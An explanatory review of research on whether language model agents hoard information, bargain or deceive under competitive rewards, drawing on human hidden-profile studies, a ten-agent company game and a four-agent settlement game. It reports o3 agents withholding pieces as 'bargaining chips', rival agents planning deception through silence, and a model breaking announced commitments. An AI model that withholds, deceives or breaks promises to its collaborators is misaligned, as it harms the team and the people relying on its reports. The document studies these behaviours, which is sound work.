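# Do language model agents hoard information or form exclusionary coalitions under competitive team rewards?

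## Background on rewards, withheld information and coalitions

A language model agent is a language model that acts over several steps by sending messages, choosing moves or using tools. Developers often run such agents in groups. One agent may plan a task while another carries it out and a third checks it, or several may bargain on behalf of different owners. Psychologists and economists have long asked whether members of human groups withhold information from each other when they compete for a reward, and whether some band together against the rest. The same questions now apply to groups of agents.

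Withholding here means not passing on information that another agent needs, whatever the reason. Hoarding means deliberately withholding information, or stockpiling a resource, to keep an advantage. An exclusionary coalition is a subgroup that coordinates for its own benefit at the expense of those left out. Scapegoating means that a group blames or punishes one of its members without adequate evidence of fault.

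### Inside a multi-agent experiment

Each agent starts with a prompt that describes its role, the rules, the available moves and a goal, such as earning as many points as possible. A controlling program then runs the rounds. For each agent in turn, it shows the information that agent may see, reads the reply as a message or a move, and updates the state of the game. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program must supply memory, usually by pasting earlier messages, or a summary of them, into the next prompt. Some experimenters also ask each agent to write a plan before acting, hidden from the other agents, though this plan may not reflect the real cause of the action. The program computes a score at the end.

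Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define these parts formally in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their description includes a set of agents, a state of the world, the actions open to each agent, a rule for how actions change the state, the observations each agent receives, permissions to send messages, and a utility function for each agent that turns outcomes into payoffs. The permission function C(i, j, t) equals 1 if agent i can write to agent j at time t and 0 otherwise. An agent's history records what it has observed, received and done, and its policy maps that history to probabilities over its next actions. The whole system has a separate objective, so agents can succeed by their own utilities while the group fails.

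If the permission function C(i, j, t) is 0 throughout, agent i's silence towards agent j is not evidence of a motive. Silence about a fact that the program has dropped from an agent's history is not evidence either, because the agent can no longer pass that fact on. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that an agent's behaviour comes from the model together with its memory, planning, tools, surroundings and feedback. The same model can therefore behave differently in two experiments that look much alike.

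"Reward" has two meanings in this research. In training, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a model's weights. In an experiment on a trained model, it is usually a sentence in the prompt and an entry in a log. The experiment doesn't change the weights, so any effect the reward has on the agent comes from its description.

### What it costs to share a fact

A pooled reward is one that the group earns and splits equally among its members. An individual reward depends only on the agent's own output. A relative reward depends on doing better than others, as in a ranking or a contest for a single prize.

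Suppose that one agent in a group of N holds a fact that would raise a teammate's output by g, and that sending it would not change the sender's own output. Under a pooled reward, the group's total rises by g and the sender's equal share of the increase is g/N. Under an individual reward, the sender's payoff does not change. Under a relative reward, defined here as an agent's own output minus the average output of the others, the sender's payoff falls by g/(N − 1), because the average of the other N − 1 agents rises by that amount.

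With four agents and a fact worth 12 points, the payoffs change as follows.

| Reward | Sender | Teammate who receives the fact | Each of the other two | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | +3 | +3 | +3 | +12 |
| Individual | 0 | +12 | 0 | +12 |
| Relative | −4 | +12 | −4 | 0 |

The relative row sums to zero because whatever one party gains under this version of the reward, the others lose. The fact still makes the group more productive, but the extra output no longer appears in the parties' combined payoff.

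The 0 in the individual row means that an agent has no reason to share or to refuse, so a small loss or gain can decide which it does. If writing the message takes 2 points off the sender's own output, the sender's three figures become +2.5, −2 and −6. An agent that stays silent under an individual reward may therefore only be avoiding the effort of writing. The hope of a favour in return would give it a reason to share.

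A relative reward makes sharing facts within a closed circle profitable. If two of the four agents swap facts, each worth 12 to the other, and tell the remaining two nothing, each swapper gains 12 from the fact it receives and loses 4 because the others' average rises, for a net gain of 8. Each outsider loses 8. If all four agents received a fact worth 12, no payoff would change. An agent that hoards facts from the group may therefore still share them with a partner.

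In a contest for a single prize, the harm from sharing information varies less smoothly than this formula implies. Passing on a fact hurts the sender only if it lowers the sender's chance of coming first, so an agent with a safe lead can share without hurting itself, and so can one that has no hope of winning.

### Rival teams

Now suppose two teams of four compete, and each member receives a quarter of its team's lead or bears a quarter of its deficit. Sending a teammate a fact worth 12 to the recipient raises the team's lead by 12 and the sender's payoff by 3, while sending it to a rival lowers both by the same amounts. The payoffs therefore favour sharing information with teammates and withholding it from rivals.

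Teammates compete with each other again if they divide the prize by individual contribution. Suppose a winning team of four receives 120 points, split in proportion to output. Each member has produced 30, so each stands to receive 30 points. One of them then passes on a fact that raises a teammate's output to 42. The sender now receives 30/132 of the prize, or about 27.3 points, and so loses 2.7 points if the team would have won anyway. Sharing the fact benefits the sender only if it raises the team's chance of winning by more than a tenth of its previous value, for example from 50% to above 55%. If the prize were split equally, any increase would be enough.

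In *Intergroup Competition Mitigates Effects of Reward Structure on Preference-Consistency Bias*, De Dreu, de Wilde and Ten Velden (2021) tested a similar setup with people. In their study, 103 groups of three students used typed chat to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job. The task was a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone holds favour the wrong option and facts held by single members reveal the right one. A group that chose correctly earned €15. Half of the groups split it equally. In the other half, only members whose own final choice was also correct shared the money, so a lone correct member would get all €15 and three correct members €5 each. De Dreu and colleagues call this an individual reward, but it also makes members rivals, because each additional correct teammate reduces the others' shares.

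When there was no other team to beat, 12% of the groups with this divided bonus chose correctly, compared with 52% of the groups with equal shares. The experimenters also offered some groups a second €15, split equally, for beating another group. Among these, 41% of the groups with the divided bonus and 50% of those with equal shares chose correctly. Competition with another group closed most of the gap, though the statistical evidence for this is a one-sided test with about 25 groups in each condition. Concealment of private facts does not seem to have been the main mechanism, since private facts made up about the same proportion of the discussion under both rewards. The divided bonus instead made members less willing to mention facts that counted against the candidate they already preferred.

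### Strategic withholding among people

Two earlier experiments in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (Toma and Butera, 2009) show clearer signs of concealment. In the first, 90 students in groups of three discussed a road accident with four suspects. Each member had 19 facts that the whole group held and three private ones, and the nine private facts together identified the culprit. The students knew which of their facts were private and kept their sheets in front of them, so forgetting is unlikely to explain a failure to mention them. Half of the groups had the goal of deciding jointly. In the other half, each member had the goal of outperforming the others by being first to offer the best solution. No money was at stake.

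Private facts made up 38% of the facts that competing groups mentioned and 65% of those that cooperating groups mentioned. The two kinds of group did not differ significantly on the facts that everyone held. All three members named the culprit in 33% of competing groups and 93% of cooperating ones. A second experiment, with 84 students, gave similar results. Private facts made up 34% of the facts mentioned in competing groups and 62% in cooperating groups, and everyone was right in 22% of competing groups and 85% of cooperating ones.

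The gap in correct answers is somewhat inflated because cooperating groups settled on an answer together, whereas in competing groups the first person to decide wrote down an answer that the others could not see. If a group counts as correct when at least one member was right, the first experiment gives 60% for competing groups and 93% for cooperating groups. The race to answer first also shortened the discussion, from an average of 216 seconds to 131. Toma and Butera respond that in cooperating groups, too, a member had proposed the eventual decision after about 131 seconds.

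It is less clear that withholding information caused the bad decisions. Competing groups made fewer statements ruling out a suspect whom one of their members had initially favoured (1.6 per group, against 4.2 in cooperating groups). In the statistical analysis, this reluctance accounted for the poor decisions and the missing facts did not, but 30 groups are too few to rule out that the missing facts also contributed.

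In the second experiment, competing members also reported more mistrust, which statistically accounted for their withholding. However, they answered the questions about mistrust after the discussion, so a tense conversation may have produced it. *Social Motives and Strategic Misrepresentation in Social Decision Making* (Steinel and De Dreu, 2004) provides some support for the idea that people withhold in self-defence. Participants gave less accurate information to a competitive decision maker than to a cooperative one. This was especially true of participants with a prosocial outlook, so it seems that people can withhold facts from a competitor without wanting to win themselves.

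Toma and Butera (2015), in their review *Cooperation Versus Competition Effects on Information Sharing and Use in Group Decision-Making*, describe a weakness of hidden profiles as a test of motives. A member who leaves out a private fact may be concealing it, or may have neglected it because it contradicts a favourite answer. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010), in *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do*, devised an "information pooling game" in which players know which facts are private and which are important. In the version described in the review, players had to photograph celebrities and each had some information about when and where they would appear. Some players were rewarded for the group's pictures and others for their own. Those rewarded for their own pictures shared less of their private information and less of the important information, and they lied more, especially about private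 facts. The lies are better evidence of strategy than the omissions, because neglect is unlikely to explain a false statement.

### Coalitions that leave someone out

The simplest model of exclusion is the three-player majority game. Players A, B and C can divide 90 points if at least two of them agree on the division, and a player alone gets nothing. A and B can agree on 45 each and leave C with 0. But C can then offer A 50 and keep 40, which leaves both better off. Now B has nothing and can offer C 50. The bargaining can continue this way indefinitely.

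An equal split has the same problem. If all three receive 30, any two of them can raise their payoffs to 45 by dropping the third. To satisfy every pair at once, each pair would need at least 90 points between them. Adding the three pairs gives 270 and counts each player twice, so the total would have to be at least 135, but there are only 90 points. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on, and here it is empty. In the lecture notes *The Core*, Narahari (2012) works through the same game with 300 points and finds that satisfying every pair would take 450.

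Agreements can last even when the core is empty. According to Narahari, players may turn down a better offer because they have signed a binding agreement, or because they fear that the next round of bargaining will leave them worse off than they are now. The number of rounds and how binding promises are therefore affect how stable an alliance looks in an experiment. The game makes exclusion profitable for two players at a time but does not require it, since 30 each is an allowed division.

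With more players, the size of the winning side can also vary. The political scientist William Riker's size principle, from *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), holds that players build a coalition "just as large as they believe will ensure winning" and no larger (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*). Suppose five players vote on how to divide 90 points and three votes are enough. Three winners can take 30 points each, but a fourth member would reduce each share to 22.5 without increasing the prize.

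Riker's principle assumes a zero-sum game and rational players who have perfect information and are free to pay each other for support. When players are unsure who will keep a promise, an extra member may be worth including, which is why the principle refers to what players believe. Damiani, in *Looking for a 'genuine Science of Politics'*, notes inaccuracies and mathematical difficulties in the original model. Robert Butterworth also criticized the principle, and Shepsle replied in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* that Butterworth's analysis omitted something important. The principle is best read as a prediction about one kind of contest. A coalition of four out of five agents might reflect caution, poor arithmetic, or a prize that grows with membership.

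### Three questions for any experiment

Silence and exclusion can have many causes, and a score alone will not separate them. It helps to ask of each experiment:

1. Did the agents choose the behaviour, or did the rules require it?
2. Were they unwilling, or were they unable to do better?
3. Was there a comparison group without rivalry?

A game in which players must vote somebody out every round will produce exclusion whatever the players are like. Most cases leave players more choice. Toma and Butera gave competing students the goal of being first but did not suggest withholding facts, so the students chose to do that themselves. A prompt that offers an agent a secret ally, or mentions deception as a possible tactic, comes closer to requiring the behaviour, so the agent's response is weaker evidence of what it would do without the suggestion.

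It is easy to mistake inability for hoarding, but experimenters can test ability in advance. De Dreu and colleagues gave 21 people all the facts about the four pilots, and 19 chose the right one, so the task was solvable with full information. Toma and Butera checked whether students could tell which of their facts were private, and 46 of 66 identified all of them correctly. Experimenters can run the same checks on language models by giving one agent every fact to see if it finds the answer, or by asking each agent to list what it alone knows. If agents fail these checks, a bad group result is not evidence that they withheld information.

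A comparison group is useful only if little else differs between the groups. Huang and colleagues keep roles, prompts and objectives fixed and change one feature of the interaction at a time, such as the fee an agent pays to jump a queue for cheap computing time. Toma and Butera's competitive instruction was less clean because it introduced a race as well as rivalry. Team names can also confound a comparison, because people tend to favour their own side even when its members share only an arbitrary label. An experimenter who sets two named teams against each other for a prize therefore also needs named teams with no prize to compete for.

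## Ten agents for whom helping costs nothing

To judge whether rivalry makes agents withhold information, it helps to know how much they withhold when they gain nothing by it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) measured this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a setting with individual rewards. Agents neither gained nor lost anything by sharing information, and each was told to maximize the whole group's revenue. Some models still did very badly. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as scripted agents that shared everything on request.

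### The setting

In each run, ten copies of one model play employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with its own set. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces drawn at random from the 100. An agent that has all four can submit the task for $10,000 and then receives a new one. If the pieces divide evenly, an agent starts with ten, and the chance that these include all four for a given task is about 1 in 19,000, so the agents depend almost completely on each other to complete tasks.

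The agents take turns in an order that changes every round. During its turn, an agent can request and send pieces of information, write to everyone and submit tasks as many times as it likes. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. The sender of a piece keeps a copy, so information spreads. An agent can also send a piece with a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from a task that uses it and costs the sender nothing.

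Agent i's own revenue, R_i, is $10,000 times the number of tasks it submits. The group's revenue, W, is the sum of all ten agents' revenues. If agent i sends a colleague the last piece of a task, W rises by $10,000 and R_i stays the same. Yadav and colleagues call this the instruction–utility gap: the instruction gives the agent a reason to send the piece, but its own payoff gives it no reason either way.

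This indifference holds for a single transfer when everyone else's behaviour is fixed, but it can fail over 20 rounds. If other agents share only in return for something, an agent that immediately gives a piece away loses a chance to ask for one in exchange. All ten agents are copies of the same model, so if one is inclined to trade, the other nine will be too.

Yadav and colleagues compare each model with a "perfect-play" ceiling. Under this policy, an agent asks for the missing pieces of its two tasks in one round and has them by the next, when it submits both tasks. Ten agents can each repeat this two-round cycle ten times, completing 200 tasks in total. Scripted agents that followed the policy completed 204 on average, slightly more because, over time, agents more often already held some of the pieces they needed.

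A total of 204 is a good standard for agents that ask and answer promptly, but the rules allow more. Since sending is free and does not require a request, every agent could send all its pieces to everyone in the first round. Each could then submit two tasks in every remaining round, for about 380 tasks in all. None of the eight models exceeded 204 on average in any version of the 20-round, ten-agent game.

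### Results for eight models

Yadav and colleagues ran each model five times. The table gives output as a percentage of the 204-task ceiling, first when the agents did everything themselves and then in two versions where the program did part of the work.

| Model | Agents do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
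| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The paper's title comes from the baseline results in the first column. o3 is a more capable model than o3-mini, but it completed 34.4 tasks per run while o3-mini completed 102.8. Across all eight models, output had almost no correlation (r = 0.16) with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is reliable, but the experiment cannot establish that capability and cooperation are unrelated in general.

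Newer evidence suggests that general capability and teamwork are related. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 more recent models on eight aspects of teamwork and found that general capability predicts much of the overall score. Models of nearly equal capability still differed by up to 11 points. In one set of tasks on sharing information, a teammate holds the fact that decides the answer but doesn't realize that it matters, and the model has to draw it out. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests on average, with scores from 74% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 94% for Gemini 4 Argon. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, passed 30%.

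Wu and colleagues scored each model only on tasks that it could solve alone with all the facts, so inability is a less likely explanation for the failures. But their information tasks measure how well a model asks for information, so they don't show whether the newer models would answer a colleague's request more reliably than o3 did.

### Taking over half of the exchange

A group can do badly because its members refuse to share, ask for the wrong things or don't submit finished work. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by having the program take over one side of the exchange at a time. When requests are automatic, the program requests every missing piece from its listed holders in every round, and the agents decide whether to send it. When replies are automatic, the program answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit.

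o3 rose from 16.9% of the ceiling to 94.9% with automatic replies. With automatic requests it reached only 15.2%. GPT-5-mini showed a similar contrast, while Gemini-2.5-Flash showed the opposite: it did well when the program asked on its behalf and poorly when it had to ask for itself. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini have a cooperation problem, because any shortfall under automatic requests must come from agents that withhold, delay or alter information. In a plain-language summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, they write that many of the models refused to help.

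The results for o3-mini don't fit this conclusion well. When the agents handled everything themselves, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and reached half of the ceiling. When the program automatically requested every missing piece, output fell by two thirds. If unwillingness to share were the whole problem, better requests should have helped, or at worst made no difference. Something about the automatic requests seems to have made the agents perform worse.

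The agents may have received too many requests. At the start of a run, ten agents with two tasks each lack about 72 pieces of information in total, so each agent can expect about seven requests per round, and more when several agents hold the same piece or earlier requests remain unanswered. To reply, an agent must copy the exact name and value of each piece into a structured list. Multiplying the average number of tasks by the average number of messages per task gives roughly 450 messages in an ordinary o3-mini run and 820 in one with automatic requests.

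Message volume cannot be the whole explanation. Perfect play involves about 1,570 messages by the same estimate, and Gemini-2.5-Pro almost reached the ceiling with automatic requests, so a language model can handle that volume. Also, GPT-5-mini's output halved even though its total message traffic hardly changed.

Another part of the explanation is that agents still had to submit their own tasks. Yadav and colleagues' appendix reports pipeline efficiency, the share of ready tasks that agents submit. For o3-mini it fell from 95.4% to 60.7% under automatic requests, while the response rate fell to 76.5%. An agent that holds all four pieces and does not submit the task loses its own $10,000, so selfishness cannot explain the omission. o3 had the same difficulty, with a pipeline efficiency of 44.6% at baseline and 42.6% with automatic requests, but 100% with automatic replies, when it did not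 have to answer anyone. Both models could ask and submit when that was their only job, but did so much less well when they also had requests to answer.

Response rates were also lower in longer runs. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both averaged 100% in 10-round runs, but 55.4% and 66.5%, respectively, in 20-round runs. Longer histories may have made requests easier to miss, or the agents may have given requests lower priority when more rounds remained. A general unwillingness to share would not explain the drop.

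Yadav and colleagues also doubled the group to 20 agents. They report that pipeline efficiency fell from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini and from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and suggest that agents struggle to process requests as the number of partners grows. The comparison is poor evidence of overload because it mixes two measures. Every 20-agent figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the nominal ceiling for a group of that size, but the ten-agent figures do not follow this formula. Dividing tasks by the nominal ceiling for both group sizes shows no general collapse. o3-mini falls from 51.4% to 46.8% and Gemini-2.5-Pro from 80.5% to 73.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 drops more, from 66.0% to 50.9%, while o3 improves slightly, from 17.2% to 18.4%.

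The ten-agent figures for pipeline efficiency also don't match the number of tasks available. GPT-4.1-mini submitted 11.8 tasks per run at an efficiency of 11.0%, which would mean about 107 tasks were ready. But the program gives out only 20 tasks at the start and one more for each submission, or about 32 in total. The measure may count a waiting task again in every round.

The response rate is also an unreliable measure of withholding. Unsolicited transfers raise it, sometimes above 100%, so they can hide unanswered requests. The scripted agents never withhold, yet they score only 85.0% in the 20-agent version. The appendix also gives two different response rates for o3-mini's baseline, 94.6% and 70.5%, with identical figures for output and messages per task. The fall to 76.5% under automatic requests is therefore weak evidence that willingness to share changed.

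A better test would have the program submit finished tasks as well as make the requests, so that the agents only had to share. Limiting the number of requests per turn would then show how much of the remaining shortfall came from overload. The decomposition shows that several models failed when they had to handle requests, but not whether they refused to share or found it difficult.

### Bargaining in the private thoughts

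Yadav and colleagues looked for evidence of intention in the "private thoughts" that each agent wrote every round and other agents could not see. They searched 8,807 of these for set phrases. Their category of "hard defection" covers explicit withholding, talk of leverage or bargaining chips, and statements about putting the agent's own tasks first. It leaves out phrases such as "wait for", which could describe either a strategy or an ordinary delay.

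Hard defection appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. The figure was 0.3% or less for each of the other five models. o3 used 27 market terms per 1,000 words, GPT-5-mini used 14, and Gemini-2.5-Pro used about one. One o3 agent wrote that a piece with a value of 100 would be "a great bargaining chip".

The agents bargained without being instructed to trade, though the prompt described a commercial setting, with a company and a board showing every agent's revenue in dollars. In a sample prompt from the middle of a run, the agent's saved thoughts include a plan to trade spare pieces, and the message history shows one agent asking another what it can offer in exchange. Agents reread such thoughts and messages in later rounds, so a few early offers could encourage trading for the rest of the run. The sample may not be an exact log, since the agent receives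 a budget figure that is missing from its list of holdings.

Haggling reduces the group's output even if every agent eventually shares. Suppose that asking for something in return and waiting for an answer lengthens the usual two-round cycle to four rounds. The group then completes 100 tasks instead of 200.

Some of o3's bargaining may also have come from a mistaken belief that sharing information meant losing something. One agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders keep their copies. The prompt tells agents to "transfer" information and does not state that they keep it. Agents could have seen that they still held a piece after first sending it, but one that had never sent anything might reasonably have expected to lose it. The "bargaining chip" remark suggests a similar confusion, because the number attached to a piece has no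 effect on what a task earns.

The agents' private thoughts are limited evidence of motive. A search for "leverage" also catches the ordinary verb, as in leveraging a colleague's data. The required reply format puts the actions before the thoughts, so an agent that follows it writes its explanation after choosing what to do. o3 and other reasoning models also reason before they reply, and the analysis did not cover that reasoning.

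Even so, o3 is the most convincing case of deliberate withholding in the experiment. It left many requests unanswered, often wrote about withholding information, and did nearly perfect work when the program replied for it. Yadav and colleagues extend the conclusion to all three models with a supposed cooperation problem, but the o3-mini results do not support it. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained hard defection, even though the runs in this analysis averaged 27.2 tasks, compared with 102.8 in the baseline table.

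### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then changed the ordinary game in three ways. An explicit protocol told the agents to request everything they needed, send information to anyone who asked for it and submit tasks as soon as possible. A bonus gave agents $1,000 for each piece of information they truthfully shared. A "limited visibility" version hid the other agents' revenue and some further information. The table shows how each change affected the number of completed tasks.

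| Model | Baseline tasks | Explicit protocol | $1,000 bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
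| o3 | 34.4 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |

The results don't fully match Yadav and colleagues' claim that the protocol helps models that lack competence and the bonus helps those that lack cooperation. Only o3 gained more from the bonus than from the protocol. GPT-5-mini doubled its output with the protocol, although the decomposition had placed it among the models that could do the work but did not share.

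It is also unclear whether o3 improved mainly because it became more willing to help. With the bonus, its response rate rose from 60.1% to 68.6% and its pipeline efficiency from 44.6% to 77.4%. With the protocol, output rose by 83% even though the response rate fell slightly, to 56.5%. Both measures are imperfect, but much of the gain may have come from less haggling and quicker submission.

The size of some gains is uncertain because the baseline varies between sets of runs. In the runs that supplied the private thoughts, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 156.4 tasks and GPT-5-mini 113.6, far more than in the baseline table. If those were ordinary runs, the protocol improved DeepSeek-R1's output by about 6% and GPT-5-mini's by 38%.

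Yadav and colleagues describe the bonus as a tiny incentive, equal to 10% of a task's value, but they pay it for each piece. A task whose owner lacks all four pieces therefore generates $4,000 in bonuses, or 40% of its revenue. If the ten agents instead shared all revenue equally, a sender would earn $1,000 whenever its piece enabled a colleague to complete a task, with no extra money needed. The experiment did not test this. The bonus also did not involve any training, unlike the information rewards that some developers use to adjust a model's weights.

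The limited-visibility version comes closest to testing rivalry, because it removed the revenue board that lets agents see who is ahead. But it also removed the public system messages and each agent's memory of its own private thoughts. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini did better in this version, but that may be because they no longer compared revenues, had less text to read, or forgot earlier plans to trade. Hiding only the board would have been a better test of rivalry.

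GPT-4.1-mini had the largest gain in that column, more than doubling its output from 11.8 tasks to 25.2, but that is still only 12% of the ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4 had the only loss, a 15% fall from 132.0 tasks to 112.2. Yadav and colleagues suggest that strong cooperators use public information to coordinate. That is plausible, but the fall could also be due to chance, because there were only five runs and the 95% confidence intervals of the two averages overlap.

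### When sharing has a price

The bonus raises the more general question of how much a small private gain or loss matters to an agent that could help another. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured this with newer models. In one version of the game, an agent can answer a question for a private reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee k to uncover a hazard in another agent's case. The partner's moves are scripted, so uncovering the hazard guarantees a team success worth 1, of which the agent receives a share α. Helping therefore earns the agent more than answering when α is greater than 0.35 + k. With a fee of 0.10, for example, the agent breaks even at a share of 45%.

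When helping left the agent's own payoff unchanged, as in the company game, the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8 always helped, GPT-5.6 Sol helped in 68.9% of choices, and Nemotron-3 Ultra helped in 2.7% (11 of 405). When helping earned 0.05 more than the alternative, all three helped in more than 99% of choices. When it earned 0.05 less, Opus helped in 14.8% and the other two never did. Such small differences in payoff largely determined whether these models helped, which makes o3's strong response to the bonus less surprising.

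Other models gave less weight to their own payoff. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the choices where helping lowered its own payoff, even though it correctly identified which option paid more. This depended on the setting. In the full game, where the agents also had to pass on a warning and act on it, Fable 5 uncovered the hazard in 55.6% of cases when there was no fee and in 5.6% when the fee was 0.15.

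A relative reward would make sharing costly in the company game too, though Yadav and colleagues did not test one. As an illustration, if each agent's reward were its lead over the average of the other nine, sending a piece that let a colleague complete a $10,000 task would cost the sender $10,000/9, or about $1,111, slightly more than the $1,000 bonus.

This calculation assumes that the colleague is sure to obtain the other three pieces, which makes the fourth decisive. If the sender instead counts its piece as a quarter of the task, sharing costs it $2,500/9, or about $278, and the bonus leaves it $722 better off. An agent could therefore accept the bonus for sharing early in a task but refuse it for the last missing piece. Smaller groups would need larger payments. With four agents instead of ten, sharing a decisive piece would cost the sender $3,333, which is $2,333 more than the bonus.

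## Shared and rival goals in a struggling settlement

Yadav and colleagues never set their agents against each other, so their results do not show the effect of rivalry. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested this by having groups of four GPT-5.4 agents supply a settlement with food and water. They told some groups to keep the settlement alive and others to compete for the largest personal stock. Competing agents sent half as many messages and planned to withhold information far more often, but they made fewer false statements. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis, gives the full rules, prompts and results.

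### The settlement game

Four regions form a ring: Forest, River, Mines and Plains. River starts with 4 units of water and 1 of food, Forest with 1 of food, Mines with 3 of gold and Plains with nothing. One agent starts in each region. The settlement starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water, and it consumes one of each every round. If either runs out before the end of the tenth round, the game stops and everyone loses.

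Each round, one event occurs in a random region, and only the agents there can see it. The event may be a discovery of supplies or gold, a threat such as a drought that strikes one to three rounds later, or a steady drain on the region's stock. Discoveries of food or water fall from 60% of events in the first four rounds to 10% in the last three, while threats and drains together rise from 20% to 60%.

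An agent begins each round by writing a private plan. It may then send one public message and one private message, each reporting on a region or promising an action. After reading the others' messages, it moves to a neighbouring region, gathers one unit, deposits supplies in the settlement or stays put. The program reminds it of only the last two rounds.

Each agent also has a one-sentence goal. The shared goal is "Ensure settlement survival." The rival goal is to finish with more food, water and gold in total than any other agent. Mixed groups contain two agents with the survival goal, one with the rival goal and one whose goal is to visit all four regions. Shi ran 50 trials for each mix of goals, which gives 2,000 agent-rounds (one agent's turn in one round) per mix.

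The rival goal is a relative reward, but the setting is mixed-motive because nobody wins if the settlement dies. The shared-goal groups also had an element of rivalry, because every agent's prompt, whatever its goal, included a rule that members of a surviving group would be ranked by personal gold.

### What rivalry changed

| Measure | Shared goal | Mixed goals | Rival goals |
|---|---|---|---|
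| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Actions spent gathering | 56% | 58% | 71% |
| Actions spent depositing | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| False or misleading messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Settlements that survived | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The fall in messages is the firmest result, because counting messages requires no judgement about what a message or a plan means. It also holds when comparing agents with the same starting position. The agent that began in Mines sent 7.3 messages per trial when all four agents shared a goal and 3.0 when all four were rivals. In mixed groups, where it was the only rival, it sent 2.5. The two agents with the survival goal in those groups sent 10.0 and 9.2, about as many as in the shared-goal groups, even though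 the rival sent few.

The drop in deposits is less surprising, since each unit an agent deposits reduces the personal total it is told to maximize under the rival goal. Rival agents still gave more than the settlement needed. Under the stated rules, 1 unit of food and 3 of water are enough to survive all ten rounds. Based on the average final stocks of surviving settlements, rival groups deposited an estimated 6.2 units of food and water per trial, compared with about 11.4 for shared-goal groups.

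Three of the 100 settlements in the two conditions died, all in the rival condition, but this is weak evidence that rivalry endangered them. If the agents' goals had no effect on survival, all three deaths would still fall in the rival condition about 12% of the time. The agents' ability can matter much more than their goals. In mixed groups of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, 2% of settlements survived when the model did no reasoning before it replied, 82% at low reasoning effort and 100% at medium effort.

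### More planned deception, fewer false statements

These two results are compatible because the rate of false messages covers only what agents said, while the rate of planned deception covers every agent-round, including those in which an agent planned to keep something private and then sent nothing.

Shared-goal agents sent 1,724 messages, of which 465 (27%) were false or misleading. Rival agents sent 830, of which 159 (19%) were. These percentages are lower than the table's because the table leaves out messages that could not be checked. Per agent-round, the rates are 23.25% for shared-goal agents and 7.95% for rival agents. Shared-goal agents produced nearly three times as many false or misleading messages because they sent about twice as many messages, and each was about 1.4 times as likely to be false or misleading.

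Rivalry increased planned deception almost entirely through withholding. Rival agents had 493 agent-rounds of planned deception, of which 92.9% (about 458) contained no deceptive message and about 35 did. Shared-goal agents had 95, of which 61.1% (about 58) contained no deceptive message and about 37 did. The mixed groups had about 30 with a deceptive message. GPT-5.4 therefore planned and told roughly the same small number of lies under every mix of goals.

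For most false statements, the agent's private plan contained no intention to deceive. In one example from the first round, a GPT-5.4-mini agent with the survival goal reported finding 3 units of water in Forest, which had none. Misleading its own team could not help it reach its goal. Shi suggests that the models tend to make plausible claims when they lack an observation, and agents that talk more have more chances to do so. If so, the high rate of false messages in shared-goal groups is due more to the models' inability to report accurately than to a motive to deceive.

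Shi and colleagues contrast the settlement with games in which agents must announce a move before they make it. In a restaurant bill-splitting game, GPT-5.2 broke its announced commitment 96.7% of the time, and in 99.9% of those cases it had already described the deviation in its private plan. They argue that when an agent is free to say nothing, planned deception shifts from false promises to silence.

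This is plausible, but the gap between 99.9% and 24.65% exaggerates the difference, because the first figure is a share of broken promises and the second is a share of all agent-rounds. Among the settlement agent-rounds with any deception, the deception was planned in 80% of those by rival agents and 19% of those by shared-goal agents. The promise games also used different models and stated the payoffs explicitly.

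### What counts as a false statement

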